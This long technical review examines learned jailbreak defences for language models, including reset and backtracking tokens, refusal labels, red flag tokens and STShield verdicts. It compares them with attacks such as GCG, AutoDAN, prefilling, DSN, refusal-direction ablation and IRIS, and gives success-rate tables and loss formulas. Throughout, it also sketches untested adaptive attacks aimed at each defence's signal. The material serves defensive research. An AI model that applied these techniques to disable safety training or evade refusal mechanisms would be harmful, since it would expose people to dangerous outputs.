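To deal with this, the attack lengthens the target as it goes. It runs GCG, the gradient-guided search over token swaps, and then has the model write an answer. If the answer begins with the target but later contains a reset, everything before the reset becomes the new target, and the search resumes with penalties along its whole length. The attack ends when the model gives the target and finishes without a reset, or when time runs out. Each prompt got up to an hour on an H100 AI processor, about four times the computing that GCG normally uses.

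Zhang and colleagues compared this attack with three that do not account for the reset token: prefilling, ordinary GCG, and AutoDAN. AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreak prompts and uses a language model to search for variations that make the target more likely. The researchers ran GCG and AutoDAN on a random sample of 200 prompts. For models without backtracking, the adaptive attack is GCG with a bigger budget.

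| Model and attack | ASR without backtracking | ASR with backtracking | Answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, adaptive | 82.0% | 27.5% | 34.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, adaptive | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
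| Llama-3-8B, AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

Backtracking lowered the success rate of every attack on both models. It worked best against prefilling, which most resembles its training, and worst against AutoDAN. These results depended on preference training. With supervised training alone, the adaptive attack succeeded 80.0% of the time on Gemma and 74.0% on Llama, and the models reset in only 1.5% of answers.

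### Was the token strong or the attack weak?

The adaptive attack did about as well as ordinary GCG, although it was designed with knowledge of the defence and had a larger budget. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reset token is hard to suppress. A backtracking model decides at every token whether to reset, and one short suffix has to influence all of those decisions, whereas a filter that reads a request once makes only one decision for the attacker to change.

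AutoDAN's results don't fit this explanation well. On Gemma it succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the attack designed for the purpose. It also provoked fewer resets, 23.5% against 34.5%, even though its objective didn't penalise them. An attacker who knows about the token can still run AutoDAN, so an informed attacker's success rate on Gemma is at least 60.0%, and the 27.5% mostly reflects a poor choice of attack.

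On Llama, the adaptive attack reduced resets from 69.0% of answers under GCG to 36.5%. But its success rate rose only from 16.5% to 21.0%, a difference that could be due to chance if each attack had 200 prompts. At least 42.5% of the answers under the adaptive attack contained no reset and were not harmful, compared with at most 31% under GCG. In many cases the search seems to have avoided the reset by giving up the harmful answer, the same conflict between two goals that Bryniarski and colleagues described in attacks on image detectors.

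AutoDAN succeeded on Llama in a different way. The model reset in 84.5% of its answers, yet 37.0% of the attacks succeeded. These figures add up to 121.5%, so in at least 21.5% of cases Llama produced the reset token and the software deleted the first attempt, but the replacement was harmful too.

A provider could prevent this by sending a fixed refusal after every reset, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. AutoDAN could then have succeeded on Llama at most 15.5% of the time, below the 21.0% reported for the adaptive attack. The same change would protect Gemma less, because at least 36.5% of AutoDAN's attacks on it succeeded without any reset.

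Zhang and colleagues suspect that AutoDAN works because its long prompts, written in the style of human jailbreaks, are unlike anything in the models' training data. They offer a similar explanation for why ordinary GCG beat prefilling on both backtracking models. That result was surprising because prefilling directly inserts the opening that GCG has to find a suffix to elicit. The gibberish in a GCG suffix may put the model into an unfamiliar state in which it detects harm in its own text less reliably. If so, these attacks weaken the model's ability to detect harm, whereas the adaptive attack targeted the signal to discard text.

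An attacker could combine the two approaches by adding the reset penalty to the score that AutoDAN uses to choose among its variations. AutoDAN already finds prompts that get harmful answers, so the penalty would only have to select those that also avoid a reset. No independent team appears to have published this or any other attack optimised against Zhang and colleagues' token. Until someone does, the highest success rate on each model is only a lower bound on what a well-informed attacker can achieve. Zhang and colleagues say that none of their models is adequately robust to jailbreaks.

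### How unlikely a reset has to be

The adaptive attack stops penalising a reset once its probability at a position falls below 0.67%. Whether that is low enough to avoid a reset depends on how the service chooses tokens.

Under greedy decoding, the model resets only if the reset token is the most probable next token, so at a probability of 0.67% it will almost never reset. Even a reset probability of 30% at some position would not cause a reset if another token had 40%. The penalty is therefore stricter than an attack on greedy decoding needs, and the search may make less progress towards the harmful answer as a result.

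Under sampling, small probabilities add up. If the probability of a reset is *q* at every token, the chance of writing *n* tokens without one is

*P*(no reset) = (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *q* = 0.0067 and *n* = 200, this is about 0.26. An attack that only just satisfies the penalty at every position would still lose about three out of four 200-token answers to a reset. A 20-token answer would get through 87% of the time, and a 500-token answer only 3% of the time. To get 200 tokens through with 90% probability, the attacker would have to lower *q* to about 0.0005 by replacing the 5 in the objective with roughly 7.5.

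In practice the probability varies from token to token and will be far below the cutoff at many positions, so 26% understates the attacker's chance. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. At 26% per attempt, five attempts give a 78% chance of at least one answer without a reset, though that answer still has to be harmful. The defence works best when the service limits repeated attempts and the harmful answer has to be long, such as detailed instructions, because a short answer such as a single name leaves very few chances for a reset.

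The provider can also move the cutoff by raising the reset token's logit. Adding 5 multiplies the token's odds by about 148, which turns a probability of 0.67% into one of about 50%. An attack tuned to the old setting would then have about a 50% chance of triggering a reset at each token that had been right at the old cutoff. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the logit made their models no safer on ordinary harmful prompts, where resets were already common. It could help more against an attack that keeps the reset probability just below a known cutoff, but an attacker who learned of the change could aim lower. False alarms would probably also increase.

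### Deleting only part of an answer

If a model writes several pages of correct code and then one offensive comment, a reset discards the code too. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to repair the offending passage instead. The model emits a backtrack token, repeats the offending words, emits a replace token and writes a substitute. Each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens, so a provider could, for instance, relax the medical policy for a medical researcher.

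They tested the method with prefilled answers that begin helpfully and turn harmful partway through. On Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, the attack succeeded 52% of the time against the standard model, 45% against a model trained to reset, and 9% against *BSAFE*. The reset model used Qi and colleagues' recipe, which trains models to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, so the 45% does not directly measure Zhang and colleagues' token.

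*BSAFE* assumes that the attacker has the weights and full knowledge of the special tokens. The test used neither, since nobody optimised the prefilled text to keep the backtrack token from appearing. Sel, Li and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of attack remain untested.

A later design, in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), does without the repeated passage. The model emits one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. The software removes that many tokens from what the user sees, and the model continues from there. With a short delay in displaying the text, this works while the model is still writing the answer.

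Sel, Keshava and colleagues first train the model on safe answers into which they have inserted harmful passages, so they know exactly how much the model should delete. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a second language model grades the model's own answers. An answer with no violation earns 1 point, as does a successful correction. An uncorrected violation loses 1 point, deleting harmless text loses 0.5, and a poor correction loses 0.2.

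Under these rules, a model that writes something harmful and deletes it gets the same reward as one that never writes it. Sel, Keshava and colleagues suggest that the training also teaches models to avoid writing harmful text in the first place, but their test gives this limited support. On harmful questions from a collection of real chats, the finished model gave harmful answers 1% of the time. When they blocked the backtracking tokens, the rate rose to 18%, close to the 22% of a model trained with conventional reinforcement learning. These figures match those they report elsewhere for Llama 3 with 1 billion weights. Nearly all of the protection came from the tokens, so a user who could suppress them would remove most of it.

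Ordinary GCG, which does nothing to suppress the backtracking tokens, succeeded against models trained to backtrack 4.7% of the time on AdvBench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI, two standard collections of harmful requests. Against models with ordinary instruction training, the rates were 65.6% and 36.5%. With only the supervised stage of backtracking training, they were 6.6% and 5.7%.

These rates are well below GCG's 32.0% and 16.5% against the original reset token, but they measure the defence only against attackers who ignore its tokens. The new design also gives attackers another target, the model's choice of how much to delete. An input that made the model delete only 5 tokens of a 50-token harmful passage would leave most of the harm in place. Zhang and colleagues' objective does not target such inputs, because it only discourages the token from appearing. Sel, Keshava and colleagues do not report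 results for AutoDAN, the strongest attack on the original token.

*CARE*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, keeps the idea of recovery but replaces the token with a separate guard model that monitors the text and triggers the rollback. An attacker then has to get past the guard as well as the model, as with any external filter.

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is by a different group from the inventors of the reset token, and it deals with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers argue that models trained on fixed examples of recovery cope badly with unfamiliar attacks because the examples differ from the models' own mistakes. In their training method, a guard model marks where the model's reasoning turns unsafe. The model then restarts from that point and earns a reward if its final answer is safe. It learns to change course in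 ordinary words, and no software deletes any text.

On a set of adversarial prompts called WildJailbreak, this raised the share of safe answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 56.0% to 95.1%. It did much less against H-CoT, a set of attacks that supply the model with reasoning in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually. Two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion weights, stayed safe only 23.5% and 37% of the time, up from 0% without the new training. All of these attacks were static, and an attacker who optimised the supplied reasoning against the trained model would presumably do better.

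## Tokens that label a request or a response

When a model emits a reset token, the software deletes the text before it. Other special tokens only label the text, and the provider decides what the software does with the label. A model that emits the label before answering can judge only the request. Labelling after the answer lets it judge the whole answer, but an attacker then has to change only one prediction. If the model can emit the label anywhere, it has many chances to notice harm.

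### A label before the answer

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Refusal Tokens*, 2024) put a label at the start of every training answer: REFUSE if the answer declines the request and RESPOND if it does not. They trained Llama-3-8B on ordinary conversations mixed with about 10,000 refusals. The trained model predicts the label first, and the rest of the answer usually matches it, because in training a refusal always followed REFUSE. The match isn't guaranteed, so the researchers had a larger model judge whether each answer was a refusal.

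A developer whose model refuses too much normally has to retrain it with a different mix of examples. If the model has learned to begin each answer with a REFUSE or RESPOND token, the developer can instead change how often it refuses by adjusting a threshold *T*. The software inserts REFUSE whenever the model gives that token a probability above *T*. For example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, the answer opens with REFUSE and explains that H. G. Wells wrote the book. With a high threshold, it opens with RESPOND and says that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

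The test set had 1,000 queries that the model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Lowering *T* increased both correct and false refusals. The trade-off was better than for a model trained without the labels, provided that the training data also included about 1,000 harmless requests that resembled the ones to decline. In another version, Jain and colleagues gave each of five reasons for refusing its own token, including safety, incomplete questions, and requests beyond the model's abilities. The software could then suppress one kind of refusal and keep the rest.

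None of this was designed to stop an attacker, and the label's position makes it easy to get around. If users can type RESPOND at the start of the answer, they make the decision themselves, and the model will tend to answer, as it did in training. RESPOND therefore has to be privileged as well as REFUSE. Prefilling the answer with ordinary words may also work, because the model was trained to emit the label only at the first position.

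A provider can close this gap by having the model predict the label before the software adds any prefilled text. But a disguised request can still get through, because the model predicts the label only once, before any harmful text exists. Xhonneux and colleagues, who developed the red flag token, found that a label at the start was much worse at detecting harm than a token that can appear anywhere.

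### A flag at any point in the answer

Xhonneux and colleagues added their token to three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5. They wanted each model to emit the token when it was writing something harmful or was about to, and otherwise to behave as before.

To make a training example, they take a harmful request *x* and a harmful answer *y*, and insert the flag at some position *i*. They also use harmless requests *x*′ with harmless answers *y*′. If *P* is the model in training and *P*<sub>0</sub> is the original model, the loss has three terms:

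*L*<sub>flag</sub> = −log *P*(flag | *x*, *y*<sub><*i*</sub>)

*L*<sub>after</sub> = *D*[*P*(*y*<sub>≥*i*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub><*i*</sub>, flag), *P*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>≥*i*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub><*i*</sub>)]

*L*<sub>benign</sub> = *D*[*P*(*y*′ | *x*′), *P*<sub>0</sub>(*y*′ | *x*′)]

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when both models give every token the same probability. The flag term falls as the model becomes more likely to output the flag partway through a harmful answer. The "after" term keeps the text that follows the flag close to what the original model would have written without it. The benign term keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. For all three models, Xhonneux and colleagues minimised the sum of these terms with weights of 3, 1 and 8.

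Suppose that partway through an answer the detective chatbot would give the murderer's name with 80% probability and some other word with 20%. After training, it might assign 50% to the flag, 40% to the name and 10% to the other word. The name is still four times as likely as the other word. If the model emits the flag, the "after" term pulls the next prediction back towards 80% and 20%. The software can then hide the flag, so that the reader sees text much like the original model's.

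Training a model to refuse is a bigger change, because the model has to learn to replace a whole answer with a different one. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that such changes are often brittle and make models worse at tasks developers want them to do. Their method instead leaves harmful answers as they were, so the protection depends on the model's existing refusals and on what the software does when it detects the flag.

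The flag can also influence the model if it stays in the text. When the prompt included examples of a model pausing to reflect after a flag, the trained model did the same. It then steered away from the harmful answer or, if the flag was a false alarm, corrected itself. The training carried over to Japanese, which Llama 3 does not officially support.

### Waiting for the flag or reading its probability

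The software can wait for the model to emit the flag, as it does with a reset token, or it can read the flag's probability at every position and raise an alarm as soon as that probability passes a threshold. Xhonneux and colleagues used thresholds of 0.001 or 0.01. Reading the flag's probability adds almost no computation, because the model already computes a probability for every token.

Reading the flag's probability makes the attacker's task much harder. Under greedy decoding, a probability of 30% can be low enough to keep the flag from appearing. To get from 30% to below 1%, the attacker has to cut the flag's odds by a factor of about 42, and to get below 0.1%, by a factor of about 430. The attacker must do this at every position in the answer, because a single position above the threshold triggers detection.

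A threshold also makes repeated attempts less useful. Suppose the flag has a 50% probability at one position in a harmful answer and almost zero everywhere else. If the software acts only when the model outputs the flag, half of all attempts get through, and someone who keeps asking will soon succeed. If the software compares the flag's probability with a lower threshold, it catches that answer every time. Another attempt may still produce a different harmful answer with a lower flag probability.

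But a threshold can miss an attack that waiting for the flag would catch. Imagine an input that holds the flag's probability at 0.9% at each of 200 positions. A threshold of 0.01 never triggers. If the model samples its tokens, though, the flag appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.009)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.84.

With a threshold of 0.1% and a probability held at 0.09%, the corresponding figure is about 16%, so the lower threshold leaves much less room for this kind of attack. A provider could also use both methods, or add up the probabilities over the whole answer and raise an alarm when the total is too high.

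Lower thresholds cause more false alarms, since a harmless answer has to stay below the threshold at every position and a long answer has more positions. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the flag in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, although they had trained it on single exchanges. Its probability stayed low while the model wrote harmless text and rose sharply once harmful text appeared. The model did not get worse at predicting the flag as the conversation grew longer.

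The software also has to read the flag token's probability before it applies a customer's logit bias. Otherwise, the customer can use the bias to hide the flag.

### What got past the red flag

In these tests, a refusal counts as a success for the defence even if the flag's probability stays low, although Xhonneux and colleagues word the rule differently in one sentence of their paper. The models could already refuse many requests before this training, so a high success rate does not by itself show that the flag helped. The useful comparison is with the same model before the flag was added.

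The defence did well against attackers who cannot see the weights. It held up against prefilling, which resembles the training, where the flag term trains the models to continue a harmful beginning with a flag. It also held up against PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the replies. The first version of the paper also reported a stronger defence against repeated sampling.

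Attackers with access to the weights did much better. Xhonneux and colleagues say the flag does not defend very well against GCG, though the models were still considerably more robust than before. They also tried continuous attacks, which alter the embeddings directly, and refusal ablation, which removes the refusal direction from the model's activations. They conclude from these tests that an attacker with enough access can get around the flag, and they warn developers not to use it as the only safeguard. Combining the flag with adversarial training, which trains the model on altered embeddings, improved robustness further.

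GCG succeeds even though its standard objective takes no account of the flag. Its suffix may work by weakening the model's ability to recognise harm, as Zhang and colleagues suspected in the case of their reset token.

Xhonneux and colleagues do not appear to have tested any attack that tries to lower the flag's own probability, in any version of the paper. The results are therefore lower bounds on what an informed attacker could do. The objective that Zhang and colleagues aimed at their reset token would need little change. For a flag with threshold *τ*, the penalty at each position becomes

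max(0, log *P*(flag | *p*, *a*, *t*<sub><*i*</sub>) − log *τ*)

where *p* is the request, *a* is the suffix and *t*<sub><*i*</sub> is the target text so far. The original penalty stops at a probability of 0.67%, which is already below a threshold of 0.01. For a threshold of 0.001, the attacker would replace the 5 in the original formula with about 6.9.

Such an attack might remove the harmful answer along with the flag and so fail, as the attack on the reset token often did. But the attacker has an advantage with the red flag, because its training is meant to leave the harmful answer intact, whereas a reset token makes the model write a second answer, which is usually safe. If the search keeps the flag below the threshold, the attacker only has to overcome the refusals that the model had already learned.

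### A verdict after the answer

In *STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model finishes its answer and then adds a one-word verdict, "safe" or "harm". If the verdict is "harm", the software replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. If the answer stops without an end-of-text token, for example at a length limit, the software adds that token and then has the model predict the verdict. An attacker therefore can't avoid the verdict by keeping the answer from ending. The provider has to hold back the answer until it is complete or risk showing text that it will later withdraw.

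The training uses 1,000 ordinary prompts, always with the verdict "safe", and 100 harmful ones. For each harmful prompt, Wang and colleagues first attack the model they are training. They change the prompt's embeddings to minimise

*L* = −log *P*(*t*, end, "safe" | *e* + *δ*)

where *e* is the list of embeddings, *δ* is the change and *t* is an agreeable opening. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to comply and also more likely to call the result safe, so the attack works on the refusal and the verdict together. It takes eight steps and moves each number in the embeddings by 0.001 per step, or at most 0.008 in all.

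The model then writes an answer to the altered prompt. If the answer contains no standard refusal phrase, Wang and colleagues treat the attack as successful and train the model to add "harm". Otherwise they train it to add "safe". They thus include an attack on their own signal in the training, which is unusual among learned interventions.

A real attacker, though, has a harder problem than the attack used in training. The training attack targets an agreeable opening followed immediately by the end of the text, which a model can reasonably label harmless because it has not yet said anything dangerous. In use, the model gives its label after a complete answer. Training partly makes up for this difference by also labelling the model's full answer, but the training attack never tries to make a full harmful answer look safe.

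The main test used 50 harmful instructions and two older open models, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter are models trained to produce adversarial suffixes. TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of rewriting at once, and LLM-Fuzzer makes variations on jailbreak templates. For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested Llama Guard as a filter on the answers.

| Model and attack | ASR with no added defence | ASR with Llama Guard | ASR with STShield |
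|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, AmpleGCG | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Vicuna-13B, AdvPrompter | 100% | 98% | 34% |
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 36% | 38% | 18% |
| Vicuna-13B, TAP | 28% | 58% | 22% |
| Vicuna-13B, LLM-Fuzzer | 78% | 62% | 28% |
| Llama-2-7B, AmpleGCG | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama-2-7B, AdvPrompter | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B, TAP | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B, LLM-Fuzzer | 6% | 0% | 10% |

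STShield helped most against the two suffix generators. The smaller differences are hard to interpret. Adding Llama Guard apparently raised TAP's success rate on Vicuna from 28% to 58%, yet a filter that only blocks answers should not make an attack more successful. Either the attacks vary widely from run to run or the scoring miscounts some answers. STShield lowered TAP's success rate on the same model from 28% to 22%, a difference of three instructions out of 50.

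The scoring may also favour STShield. An attack counts as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase, even if the answer is a harmless, rambling reply to a garbled suffix. Llama Guard checks for harmful content and would correctly allow such a reply. STShield learned its verdicts from the same test for refusal phrases, so it may block the reply and be credited with stopping an attack. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the answers, which measures harm better.

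They call all five attacks adaptive, but they describe none that tries to obtain the verdict "safe". They assume a black-box attacker, but also say that this attacker can use gradients, which would require white-box access. The figures in the table are again only lower bounds for an attack aimed at the verdict.

Such an attack could use the training objective but swap tokens instead of changing the embeddings. To avoid the short-target problem, it could lengthen the target as it runs, as Zhang and colleagues' attack did, so that the search works on the verdict that follows a full answer.

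A threshold would help here too. In the system Wang and colleagues describe, the software acts on whichever verdict the model predicts. If "safe" and "harm" are the only likely words, the attacker needs to give "safe" a probability just above 50%. If the provider released an answer only when that probability exceeded 99%, the attacker would have to raise the logit of "safe" about 4.6 above that of "harm", but the check would also reject harmless answers more often.

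## How attacks keep a refusal from starting

Most models refuse in ordinary words rather than with a special token, usually starting with the first word of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two open chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". An attacker who can prevent those opening words often gets the whole harmful answer.

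### Safety training that covers only the opening

Qi and colleagues showed that starting an answer with the opening words of a refusal can make even models without safety training give far fewer harmful answers. The pre-trained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test instructions. When the researchers prefilled each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Since pre-trained models already tend to continue an apology as a refusal, safety training can make a model look safe just by making such openings more likely.

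Qi and colleagues took harmful answers from another model and compared the probabilities that each chat model and its pre-trained version gave to every next token. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the pre-trained version would. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Suppose safety training cuts the probability that the detective chatbot begins an answer with "The murderer" to 0.1%, but leaves a 90% chance that it gives the name once it has written those words. The chatbot then reveals the murderer this way in only 0.09% of its answers, so it passes an ordinary test. But an attacker who can make it start with "The murderer" gets the name 90% of the time.

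Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse anywhere but at the start of an answer. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises answers that the model writes, and once nearly all its answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, the model gets little training on how to continue after a harmful opening.

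Attackers can keep a model from refusing by prefilling the first tokens of a harmful answer, which the model then continues. When Qi and colleagues prefilled five tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time. Prefilling 40 tokens raised the rate only to 57.0%.

An adversarial suffix can make a model begin with agreement even when the attacker can't write any of the model's reply. GCG's standard objective only makes an agreeable opening more probable, which is enough when the model tends to go on and give the rest of the answer.

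Repeated sampling needs no search, because a randomly sampled response will sometimes start without a refusal, and the model then continues from that opening. Qi and colleagues got harmful answers to 54.9% of their instructions by varying the temperature and other sampling settings.

### Training a refusal to start late

To make the safety training deeper, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse partway through a harmful answer. Each example combines a harmful instruction *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and a refusal *r*. The training minimises the average of

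*L* = −0.2 · log *P*(*r* | *x*, *h*<sub>≤*k*</sub>) − 0.8 · log *P*(*y*′ | *x*′)

where *x*′ is a harmless instruction and *y*′ is the original model's answer to it. The second term keeps ordinary answers as they were. Half the time *k* is zero, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The examples read oddly, since a set of instructions breaks off mid-sentence into an apology, but 256 harmful examples were enough to change the model's behaviour.

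| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before | ASR after deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model became only slightly less helpful. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

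After the training, which imitates prefilling, prefilling attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. The longest prefilled text had 40 tokens, well within the 100 that the training covered. GCG remained more effective, as it did against Zhang and colleagues' reset token. Its standard objective targets only the opening of the answer, and this model can still refuse after that. An informed attacker would lengthen the target as the search proceeds, as Zhang and colleagues did, or penalise refusals throughout the answer, so GCG's success rates of 18.4% and 19.0% are lower bounds on what such an attacker could achieve.

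### Penalising the words of a refusal

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, built an attack, DSN, that penalises refusals explicitly. They argue that refusals make an easier target than harmful answers, because a harmful answer can take countless forms while most refusals draw on a small stock of phrases. DSN adds a second term to GCG's objective:

*L* = *L*<sub>affirmative</sub> + *α* · *L*<sub>refusal</sub>

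The first term falls as an agreeable opening becomes more likely. The second rises as any phrase on a list of common refusals becomes more likely, wherever in the answer it could begin. The weight *α* sets the balance between them.

DSN discourages refusals by minimising −log(1 − *P*(refusal)), which changes little once refusals are rare. Cutting the probability of a refusal from 99% to 1% lowers this loss by 4.6, but cutting it from 1% to 0.01% lowers it by only about 0.01. If the attacker instead reversed the usual training loss and minimised log *P*(refusal), each cut would lower the loss by about 4.6. That loss has no lower limit, so the search could keep making refusals less likely, with little practical effect, instead of making the harmful answer more likely. Zhang and colleagues solved the same problem in their attack on the reset token by ending the penalty at a fixed probability.

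Zhou and colleagues also changed the first term. In a trial with ordinary GCG, the suffix with the lowest loss was not the one that succeeded most often. They attribute this to averaging the loss over all the target's tokens. With a ten-token target, for example, one suffix might give the first token a probability of 1% and the other nine 99% each, for an average loss of 0.47. Another might give every token 60%, for an average loss of 0.51. GCG would select the first suffix, although the model would start the way the attacker wants only once in a hundred attempts. DSN therefore gives the early tokens more weight. Zhou and colleagues report that the new objective works on a range of models and also with search methods other than GCG.

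These attacks are hard to score because the usual metric, the number of answers without refusal phrases, is almost exactly what DSN optimises. Zhou and colleagues show that this metric can count an attack as successful when the model agrees to write a guide but then changes the subject or keeps repeating its opening sentence. It can also count an attack as failed when the model gives the harmful instructions but adds that they are illegal. The researchers therefore combined the results from a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers, a model that checks whether an answer contradicts itself, and GPT-4.

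### The refusal direction

A list of phrases covers only the refusals its author thought of. An attacker who has the model's weights can instead look for the internal mechanism that produces refusals, however they are worded. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched for this mechanism in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

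They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the template tokens that come after the instruction, when the model has read the request but written nothing. At a given layer and token position, the candidate direction is the difference between the two averages:

*r* = mean(activations on harmful instructions) − mean(activations on harmless instructions)

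This gives one candidate for each combination of layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tested them all on further instructions and kept the one that best switched refusal off and on without otherwise changing the model much.

To switch refusal off, they removed the direction from every activation, which researchers call ablation. If *r̂* is the direction scaled to length 1, each activation *a* becomes

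*a*′ = *a* − (*r̂* · *a*) *r̂*

This is the same subtraction that Bryniarski and colleagues applied to gradients. It removes only the part of the activation that lies along *r̂*. The models, which had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, then answered many of them. Adding *r* to the activations had the opposite effect, and Gemma-7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

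Anyone who holds the weights can make the ablation permanent by editing them so that no layer writes along *r̂*. For a model with 70 billion weights, this cost less than $5 in computing and needed no examples of harmful answers. On HarmBench, another standard collection of harmful requests, the edited Qwen-72B gave harmful answers 78.0% of the time. The edited Llama-2-7B did so 79.9% of the time, but only 22.6% when given its default safety instructions. Most models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

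An attacker who can only write prompts can still change a model's activations indirectly. Arditi and colleagues took one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen-1.8B and appended it to 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. Without a suffix, the activations at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction. A random suffix of the same length made little difference, but with the adversarial suffix the activations pointed along that direction only about as strongly as they did for harmless instructions.

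The researchers also traced part of the mechanism to attention heads, components of a language model that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction, but with the adversarial suffix in place, they drew on the suffix instead. The researchers tested only one suffix on one very small model, so the result shows that suppression can happen, but not how often it explains a successful attack.

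If suffixes work by suppressing refusal, keeping refusal active should stop them. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each active on only a few kinds of text. Keeping two refusal features active made GCG suffixes much less successful. But the suffixes came from searches against models without this protection, so the attack was static.

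### Suppression as the objective

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, turned the suppression into an objective, which they call IRIS. For a request *q*, a suffix *x* and a target answer *y*, it is

*L*(*x*) = −(1 − *β*) · log *P*(*y* | *q*, *x*) + *β* · Σ (*r̂* · *a*)<sup>2</sup>

The sum runs over the activations *a* of the last input token at every layer. Because the terms are squared, the search moves the activations towards zero along the refusal direction rather than past it. The weight *β* was 0.75 in the best version.

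The target *y* is also new. Most attacks aim for a stock opening that the model might never use. Huang and colleagues instead removed the refusal direction from the model's activations and used its answer to the request as the target, so the search aims for text the model would naturally write if it didn't refuse.

On 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 2% of the time with its usual objective and 58% with IRIS. A version of IRIS that kept the standard opening reached 50%, so most of the gain came from suppressing the refusal direction.

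Huang and colleagues then tested whether a suffix made for one request works on others. With ordinary GCG on Llama-2, suffixes succeeded on their own requests 34% of the time. The best of the 50 suffixes, applied to every request, succeeded 88% of the time. The searches must therefore have stopped far short of finding the best suffix for each request. An evaluator can strengthen the attack with little extra computation by trying every suffix on every request.

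The best suffixes also transferred to models that the search had not used. All the suffixes in the next table came from Llama-3-8B, and the test used 50 new AdvBench requests.

| Target model | GCG | GCG with IRIS | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 22% | 60% | 86% |

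AutoDAN's handwritten starting prompt explains much of its success. On GPT-4o, AutoDAN succeeded 56% of the time without IRIS, and adding IRIS, which suppresses the refusal direction, raised that to 76%. IRIS also added 20 percentage points to the success rate of GCG, which doesn't use a handwritten prompt, raising it from 2% to 22%.

Reasoning models did not reliably resist the attack. AutoDAN with IRIS succeeded 48% of the time on o1-preview, 54% on o1-mini, 66% on o3-mini and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. But they show that an attacker in early 2025 could prepare a suffix on a small open model and use it against commercial services that revealed neither weights nor probabilities.

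IRIS also got past circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to become incoherent when its activations resemble those behind harmful output. Against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, a single suffix succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests, and for 65% of requests at least one of 50 suffixes worked. Huang and colleagues report a rate of 2.5% for GCG, even though GCG had white-box access to the defended model and the IRIS suffix came from the undefended one.

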